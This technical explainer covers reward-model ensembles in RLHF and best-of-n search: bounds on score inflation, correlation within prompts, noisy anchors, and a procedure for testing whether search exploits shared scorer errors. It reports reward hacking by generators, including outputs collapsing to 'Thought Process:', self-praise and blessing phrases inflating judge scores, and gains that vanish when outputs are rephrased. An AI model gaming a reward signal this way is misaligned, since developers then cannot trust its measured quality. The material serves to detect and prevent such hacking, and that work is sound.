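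Some training algorithms also rescale the reward. In GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, the generator writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that this treats unreliable rewards the same as reliable ones. Subtracting the mean also cancels any penalty that is equal for the whole group, so if the ensemble members disagree equally about every response to a prompt, the generator still receives a full-strength training signal. Lowering the weight of such prompts, or leaving them out, works better in that case than increasing λ.

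## Testing the ensemble against search for its errors

An ensemble can do well on a fixed set of labelled outputs and still fail under search, because search goes through new outputs and returns those with the highest scores, including many that the ensemble overrates. Suppose an ensemble badly overrates one response in 100 and scores the rest correctly. This lowers its accuracy on the test set by about one percentage point at most. In best-of-64, however, there is a 47% chance that a prompt's candidates include at least one overrated response, and if they do, the search will probably select one.

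Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, was a good guide to best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out one reason, which is that the reward model scores only the generator's current outputs during reinforcement learning, and these can be quite unlike the benchmark's. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that averages over held-out prompts can also mislead, because they miss differences among the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training most.

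### Correlation across prompts and within them

A common check on a scorer is to correlate its scores with trusted labels over all prompts and responses. Much of that correlation can come from differences between prompts, since some get better answers than others. A scorer that gives 90 to every answer to an easy prompt and 20 to every answer to a hard one will correlate well with the labels, but it can't choose between two answers to the same prompt.

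*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Picking the top-scoring response captured only 21% of a perfect judge's gain over a random pick.

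Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Reward models return finer-grained numbers and should tie less often. Adding deliberately bad responses to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82, but the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

Five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts showed the same pattern:

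| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

On this benchmark, a judge needed a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to capture half of the possible gain. Calibrating the scores with an increasing function improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the gain practically unchanged, because such a function doesn't reorder the candidates.

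The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and most of the candidates came from different models or system prompts. A pilot used four answers from one generator, which is closer to ordinary best-of-n. In that pilot, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the judge captured 2% of the possible gain, though the 2% is a rough estimate because there were only 24 prompts.

### How far search can inflate a score

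Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much the ensemble overrates the response it chooses. Let z be the error in the members' average score for a candidate, leaving out any offset that applies to every response to the prompt, and let v be the variance of z. If the errors are normally distributed, then for best-of-n

average overrating of the chosen response ≤ √(2v log n).

To see why, let M be the largest of the n errors. The ensemble can't overrate its choice by more than M, so a limit on the average of M is enough. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is one of the n values of e^(tz), so it's no larger than their sum. When z is normal with variance v, e^(tz) averages e^(t²v/2), so e^(tM) averages at most n·e^(t²v/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, which means that e^(t × average of M) is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

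average of M ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). The candidates' errors needn't be independent.

The variance v comes from the formula for averaging correlated errors. With an error correlation ρ of 0.4 and members whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the limits are:

| Members | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
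| 1 (v = 1) | 2.35 | 2.88 | 3.72 |
| 5 (v = 0.52) | 1.70 | 2.08 | 2.68 |
| Unlimited (v = 0.4) | 1.49 | 1.82 | 2.35 |

An ensemble with unlimited members at n = 1,024 has the same limit as a single model at n = 16, because log 1,024 is 2.5 times log 16, which exactly offsets the reduction in v from 1 to 0.4. More generally, such an ensemble at n has the limit of a single model at n^ρ. A developer who adds members and then uses them to justify a much larger search can easily end up with as much overrating as before.

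Although the limits are equal, the actual errors can differ. With independent normal errors, the largest of 16 averages 1.77 for the single model and the largest of 1,024 averages about 2.05 for the unlimited ensemble, so the ensemble does slightly worse. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the overrating never exceeded 56% of its limit.

They also prove that the chosen response falls short of the best candidate by at most 2√(2v log n) on average. This bound is less useful because it allows a shortfall of 4.7 for the unlimited ensemble at n = 1,024, while a random pick falls short by only about 3.2 if true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

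Both results require errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and measuring the variance on ordinary outputs doesn't establish that. A rare exploit that adds ten points to a score may hardly affect the measured variance and still produce the top-scoring output in every large search. The results extend to a search that uses earlier scores to choose new outputs only if the errors stay within the same limits given everything the search has already found. Reinforcement learning can violate that condition because the generator learns which outputs the members overrate.

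### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

The proof that scores alone can't expose a shared error takes only a few lines. Write member j's score for a response as

score = q + b_j + e_j,

where q and b_j are true quality and the member's offset, as before, and e_j combines the shared error with the member's own. Now choose any amount h, which can differ from response to response. Add h to every member's error and subtract it from true quality. The score becomes (q − h) + b_j + (e_j + h), which is what it was before.

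Every quantity that anyone could calculate from the scores, including the members' disagreement, therefore stays the same too.

Low disagreement can even accompany a greater risk. If the members have equal error variance σ² and no differences in offset, the average disagreement (measured as a variance) is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement among members and the variance of the averaged error always add up to σ². With five members and ρ = 0, disagreement is 0.8σ² and the averaged error has variance 0.2σ². With ρ = 0.9, disagreement drops to 0.08σ² and the error variance rises to 0.92σ². Low disagreement can therefore mean that the members are accurate or that they share mistakes, and telling these cases apart requires an anchor.

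### When the anchor is noisy

Noise in a numerical anchor, like wrong labels on pairs, can look like an error the members share, because each mistake in the anchor shifts every member's measured error by the same amount. If the anchor's errors have variance τ² and are uncorrelated with the members' errors, they add τ² to the variance of each member's measured error and to the covariance between each pair of members.

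Suppose the members' errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and the anchor's have variance 0.5. The measured correlation is (0.2 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.47. Five members then seem to be worth 1.7 independent ones when they are worth 2.8, and a developer might replace good members because of the anchor's errors.

Two anchors with independent errors solve this. Measure one member's error against anchor 1 and another's against anchor 2, and the covariance of the two measurements contains only what the members share, because the anchors' mistakes average out. The same idea gives v for the ensemble. For each prompt:

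1. Take two random responses and subtract anchor 1's rating of each from its combined score.
2. Subtract one result from the other, which removes the prompt's offset.
3. Repeat with anchor 2 and multiply the two differences.

Half the average of these products over many prompts estimates v. In a simulation where the true v was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab's estimate was within 0.002 of it, however noisy the anchors were.

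Real anchors may not be independent. If two groups of raters share a bias, their common error still inflates the estimate. It's worse if an anchor shares an error with the ensemble's members. If raters overrate confident answers as much as the reward models do, the measurements won't show that error.

A second learned judge is a risky anchor. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. An exact checker and careful human raters would be a better pair of anchors.

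### Six combining rules on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab's main experiment with real models used five reward models and 320 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, generated 32 answers to each problem. Afrin and Shihab used some of the problems to choose the weights and settings, and another 120 to compare six combining rules, with the known answers as the anchor.

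| Rule | Share of chosen answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the error covariance | 10.8% |

On 120 problems, the gap between 10.0% and 10.8% is one answer, and no rule was clearly better or worse than the plain mean.

The benefit of using an ensemble at all was clearer. Compared with the average result for one member, the full ensemble of five considerably reduced the overrating of the chosen answer, by 0.107 points (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). It raised the share of right answers only a little, by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

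This is weak evidence about how to build a verifier. The paper is a preprint, and the comparison covers one task and one generator that gets only 3% of its answers right. Only 41% of the problems had a right answer among the 32, so no rule could have succeeded on the other 59%. The rules might also rank differently with a stronger generator.

An earlier run by the same authors measured correlation among trained reward models, which is less common than measuring it among prompted judges. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The anchor was another reward model, so its errors probably lowered that estimate.

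They also tried to use their theory to derive a certificate, a guaranteed limit on overrating that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. On GSM8K it was too loose to use. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 test problems was about 0.61. Every limit was as large as the score scale allowed, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs of responses.

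### How often every member fails together

The earlier example of four members that all have to accept showed that pairwise correlations don't determine how often every member is wrong at once. This holds even when the correlations are all zero. Suppose each of three members accepts half of the wrong outputs, and any two members both accept a quarter of them. If the errors are fully independent, one wrong output in eight is accepted by all three. But the wrong outputs could instead fall into four equal groups, with three groups each accepted by a different single member and the fourth accepted by all three. The pairwise figures are the same, but a quarter of the wrong outputs are accepted by all three. If one group is accepted by no member and the other three are each accepted by a different pair, the pairwise figures are again the same, but no wrong output is accepted by all three.

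Chen (2026) proves the general result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures its importance across 67 language models. On 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a version that used every pair separately predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few of the 17 could be faults in the answer key.

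The gap between the predicted and observed rates grew with the number of models. The prediction was necessarily exact for randomly chosen pairs, but the observed rate rose gradually to 2.5 times the prediction for all 67 models. An ensemble of four should be less affected than a pool of dozens. However, Chen counted failures on a fixed set of questions, whereas search selects outputs that every scorer misjudges.

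For each of 79 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers, all of them got the same ten questions wrong. A test on multiple-choice data could therefore badly underestimate shared failures in free text.

Measuring how often every member accepts a wrong output takes many labels. If 200 labelled wrong outputs include none that every member accepts, the true rate for outputs of that kind is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.3% would take about 1,000 labelled wrong outputs.

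Highly accurate judges can still be wrong on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight judges, for a panel of 11, raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.4 to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

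Hossain and colleagues also found that the average correlation ρ can fall while majority decisions get worse. This happens when a group of judges shares a weakness that the others don't have. Tracking ρ over time therefore can't replace checking the combined verdict against an anchor.

### Errors that cluster within a training group

GRPO trains on groups of answers to the same prompt, and one verifier's errors may occur together within a group, however different it is from the other verifiers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this on 24,998 groups of eight maths answers from a small Qwen model, checked by rule-based programs. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53. By the usual formula, eight answers gave only as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

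A likely cause is that answers to one prompt tend to take the same form. If a program can't recognise that two fractions are equal, it may reject all the correct answers in a group. The correlation was 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, but about zero for answers with units. Part of the correlation could also come from prompt difficulty, because a verifier that errs independently on each answer, but more often on hard prompts, would show the same pattern. Xin doesn't separate the two explanations. Adding more verifiers doesn't make a group's answers less alike, although a better parser would remove some of the errors.

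Clustered errors may be no more harmful than scattered ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and deliberately corrupted 10% of the test results. When they reversed the results for whole groups, the final validation reward was 0.883, compared with 0.884 without corruption. When they scattered the reversals across individual test results, it was 0.852. Reversing a whole group flips the direction of its training signal. If this happens to a share p of groups, the expected signal shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal strength, or 80% here, but it still points the right way.

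These runs used only two to six seeds for each figure. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the errors each time the model saw a prompt, so the results don't cover a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. The dangerous errors are probably those that affect only some answers in a group, because training then favours whatever feature those answers have.

### Running the test

The test needs the real generator, the finished ensemble and prompts like those in the intended use.

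1. Set aside an anchor before the search begins. Nobody should use it to choose members, fit weights or set λ, and no member should have trained on its labels. If the anchor is noisy, get a second, independent one for at least a few hundred outputs.
2. Increase the search in stages, and continue past the level that the real system will use. For best-of-n, take n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, up to at least four times the planned n. For reinforcement learning, save checkpoints and have each one answer the same held-out prompts.
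3. Plot the ensemble's score and the anchor's rating against n, or against training steps. Plot the top 5% of scores separately as well, since a problem can appear there while the averages still look good.
4. Record simple features of the chosen outputs at every stage, such as length, number of lists, repeated phrases and the most common opening words. These need no labels, so a program can track them on every output.
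5. Read the outputs that every member scores highly. Sort by the minimum score and take the top 50, together with 50 ordinary outputs, without marking which is which. As the lists and long summaries in the T5 experiments showed, exploits can get past every member.
6. Decide whether to continue, stop or retrain, using a rule written down before anyone has seen the results.

Two simple additions help with step 5. One is to score some outputs that are certainly bad, such as an empty reply, a single colon or a confident opening with nothing after it. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run against a judge that overrated such openings, in which 94% of the generator's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The other is to have a different model rephrase the highest-scoring outputs without changing their content, then score them again. In another study from their survey, 43% of the reward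 gained in training disappeared after rephrasing, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording.

### Reading the curves

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the optimised score and a held-out reference score as the measure of overoptimisation. This gap grows even when search is working well. Suppose true quality has variance 1 and the ensemble's averaged error has variance 0.52, both normally distributed. The top-scoring response out of 16 then has a mean score of 2.2 and a mean quality of 1.4. With 1,024 responses, the means rise to 4.0 and 2.6. The gap has nearly doubled, but the larger search still finds much better responses. A fall in the reference score is much stronger evidence of overoptimisation, and a plateau means that further search is wasting compute.

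In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) combine the gap with a second signal to identify when hacking starts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They count hacking as starting at the first step where both the gap and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature pass set thresholds. Requiring both signals avoids mistaking an ordinary increase in the gap for an exploit.

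The generator learned to collect the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. A developer who checks only every 300 steps could miss the whole transition.

Hacking started sooner with features that were already associated with good answers. On the instruction-following task, Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding a feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. The odds ratio was 1.09 for particular words, where hacking started at step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, where it started at step 478. It makes sense to watch features such as length most closely if they are already more common among right answers.

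The results also show why a general benchmark with a language-model judge is a poor anchor. A generator rewarded for phrases of blessing scored 43.2 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, while one trained without that bonus scored 47.4. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares responses, they scored 10.7 and 10.6, respectively.

One training run without hacking isn't enough to rule it out. *SimHack* (2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems in which the start of hacking depended on the training settings, chance, and how often the generator hacked at the beginning. Sampling more outputs per prompt made hacking start earlier, so the test should use the same number of outputs per prompt as the real training run. If an exploit appears in half of all runs, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, while three runs with different seeds have a 12.5% chance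 of all missing it.

### When to stop and when to retrain

The choice of n should rest on comparing results on the same prompts. Suppose there are 400 prompts, and moving from n = 64 to n = 256 turns a right answer into a wrong one on 30 of them and a wrong answer into a right one on 14. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, so going back to n = 64 would be reasonable. A split of 24 to 20 would not justify a change.

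A significance test should count each prompt once, however many members the ensemble has. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations, a difference between two sets of responses looked significant in 79% of their resampled tests on one category of prompts. Counting each pair once reduced this to 52%.

If quality peaks at a level of search that still gives useful results, stopping the search there is enough. If it peaks too early, the ensemble needs to change, and the members' scores on the failed outputs show which change to try first. If one member scored them far above the rest, replacing that member or using the median may fix the problem. If all of them scored the outputs highly, the ensemble needs new information, such as labels for those outputs or a different kind of checker.

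After any change to the ensemble, the whole test has to be repeated with newly generated outputs, because search may find another shared error. It's also worth repeating the test when the generator changes, since frozen judges become outdated. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generators became stronger.

Anyone who uses the anchor to pick the best of many checkpoints is also searching against it. Holding back some labelled prompts for a single final check guards against this.

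The table lists what the test is likely to turn up.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Score and anchor both rise, with a growing gap | Normal effect of selecting high scores | Continue, and keep checking the anchor |
| Score rises, anchor falls, members agree | Shared error | Go back to less search; label the failures and retrain, or add a different kind of checker |
| Score rises, anchor falls, one member is far above the rest | Search is exploiting that member | Replace it, or use the median or a disagreement penalty |
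| High overall correlation, but best-of-n barely beats a random pick | Members recognise easy prompts but can't rank the candidates | Measure correlation within prompts; look for ties; choose members on similar candidates |
| One length, format or opening spreads among high scorers | The generator has found a shortcut | Return to an earlier checkpoint; add a program that checks for the feature |
| Scores drop when another model rephrases the winners | Members reward wording | Add comparisons that differ in content but not in style |
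| Every answer in many training groups gets the same reward | Prompts are too easy or too hard, or the checker mishandles an answer format | Read a sample of the groups; fix the parser or change the prompts |
| Members seem highly correlated, but only against one anchor | Noise in that anchor | Add a second, independent anchor |
| Good results on old outputs, poor results on new ones | The generator has changed | Label fresh outputs, then recalibrate or retrain |
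| One seed fails and the others don't | Chance decides whether training finds the exploit | Treat the exploit as real and fix it before a long run |
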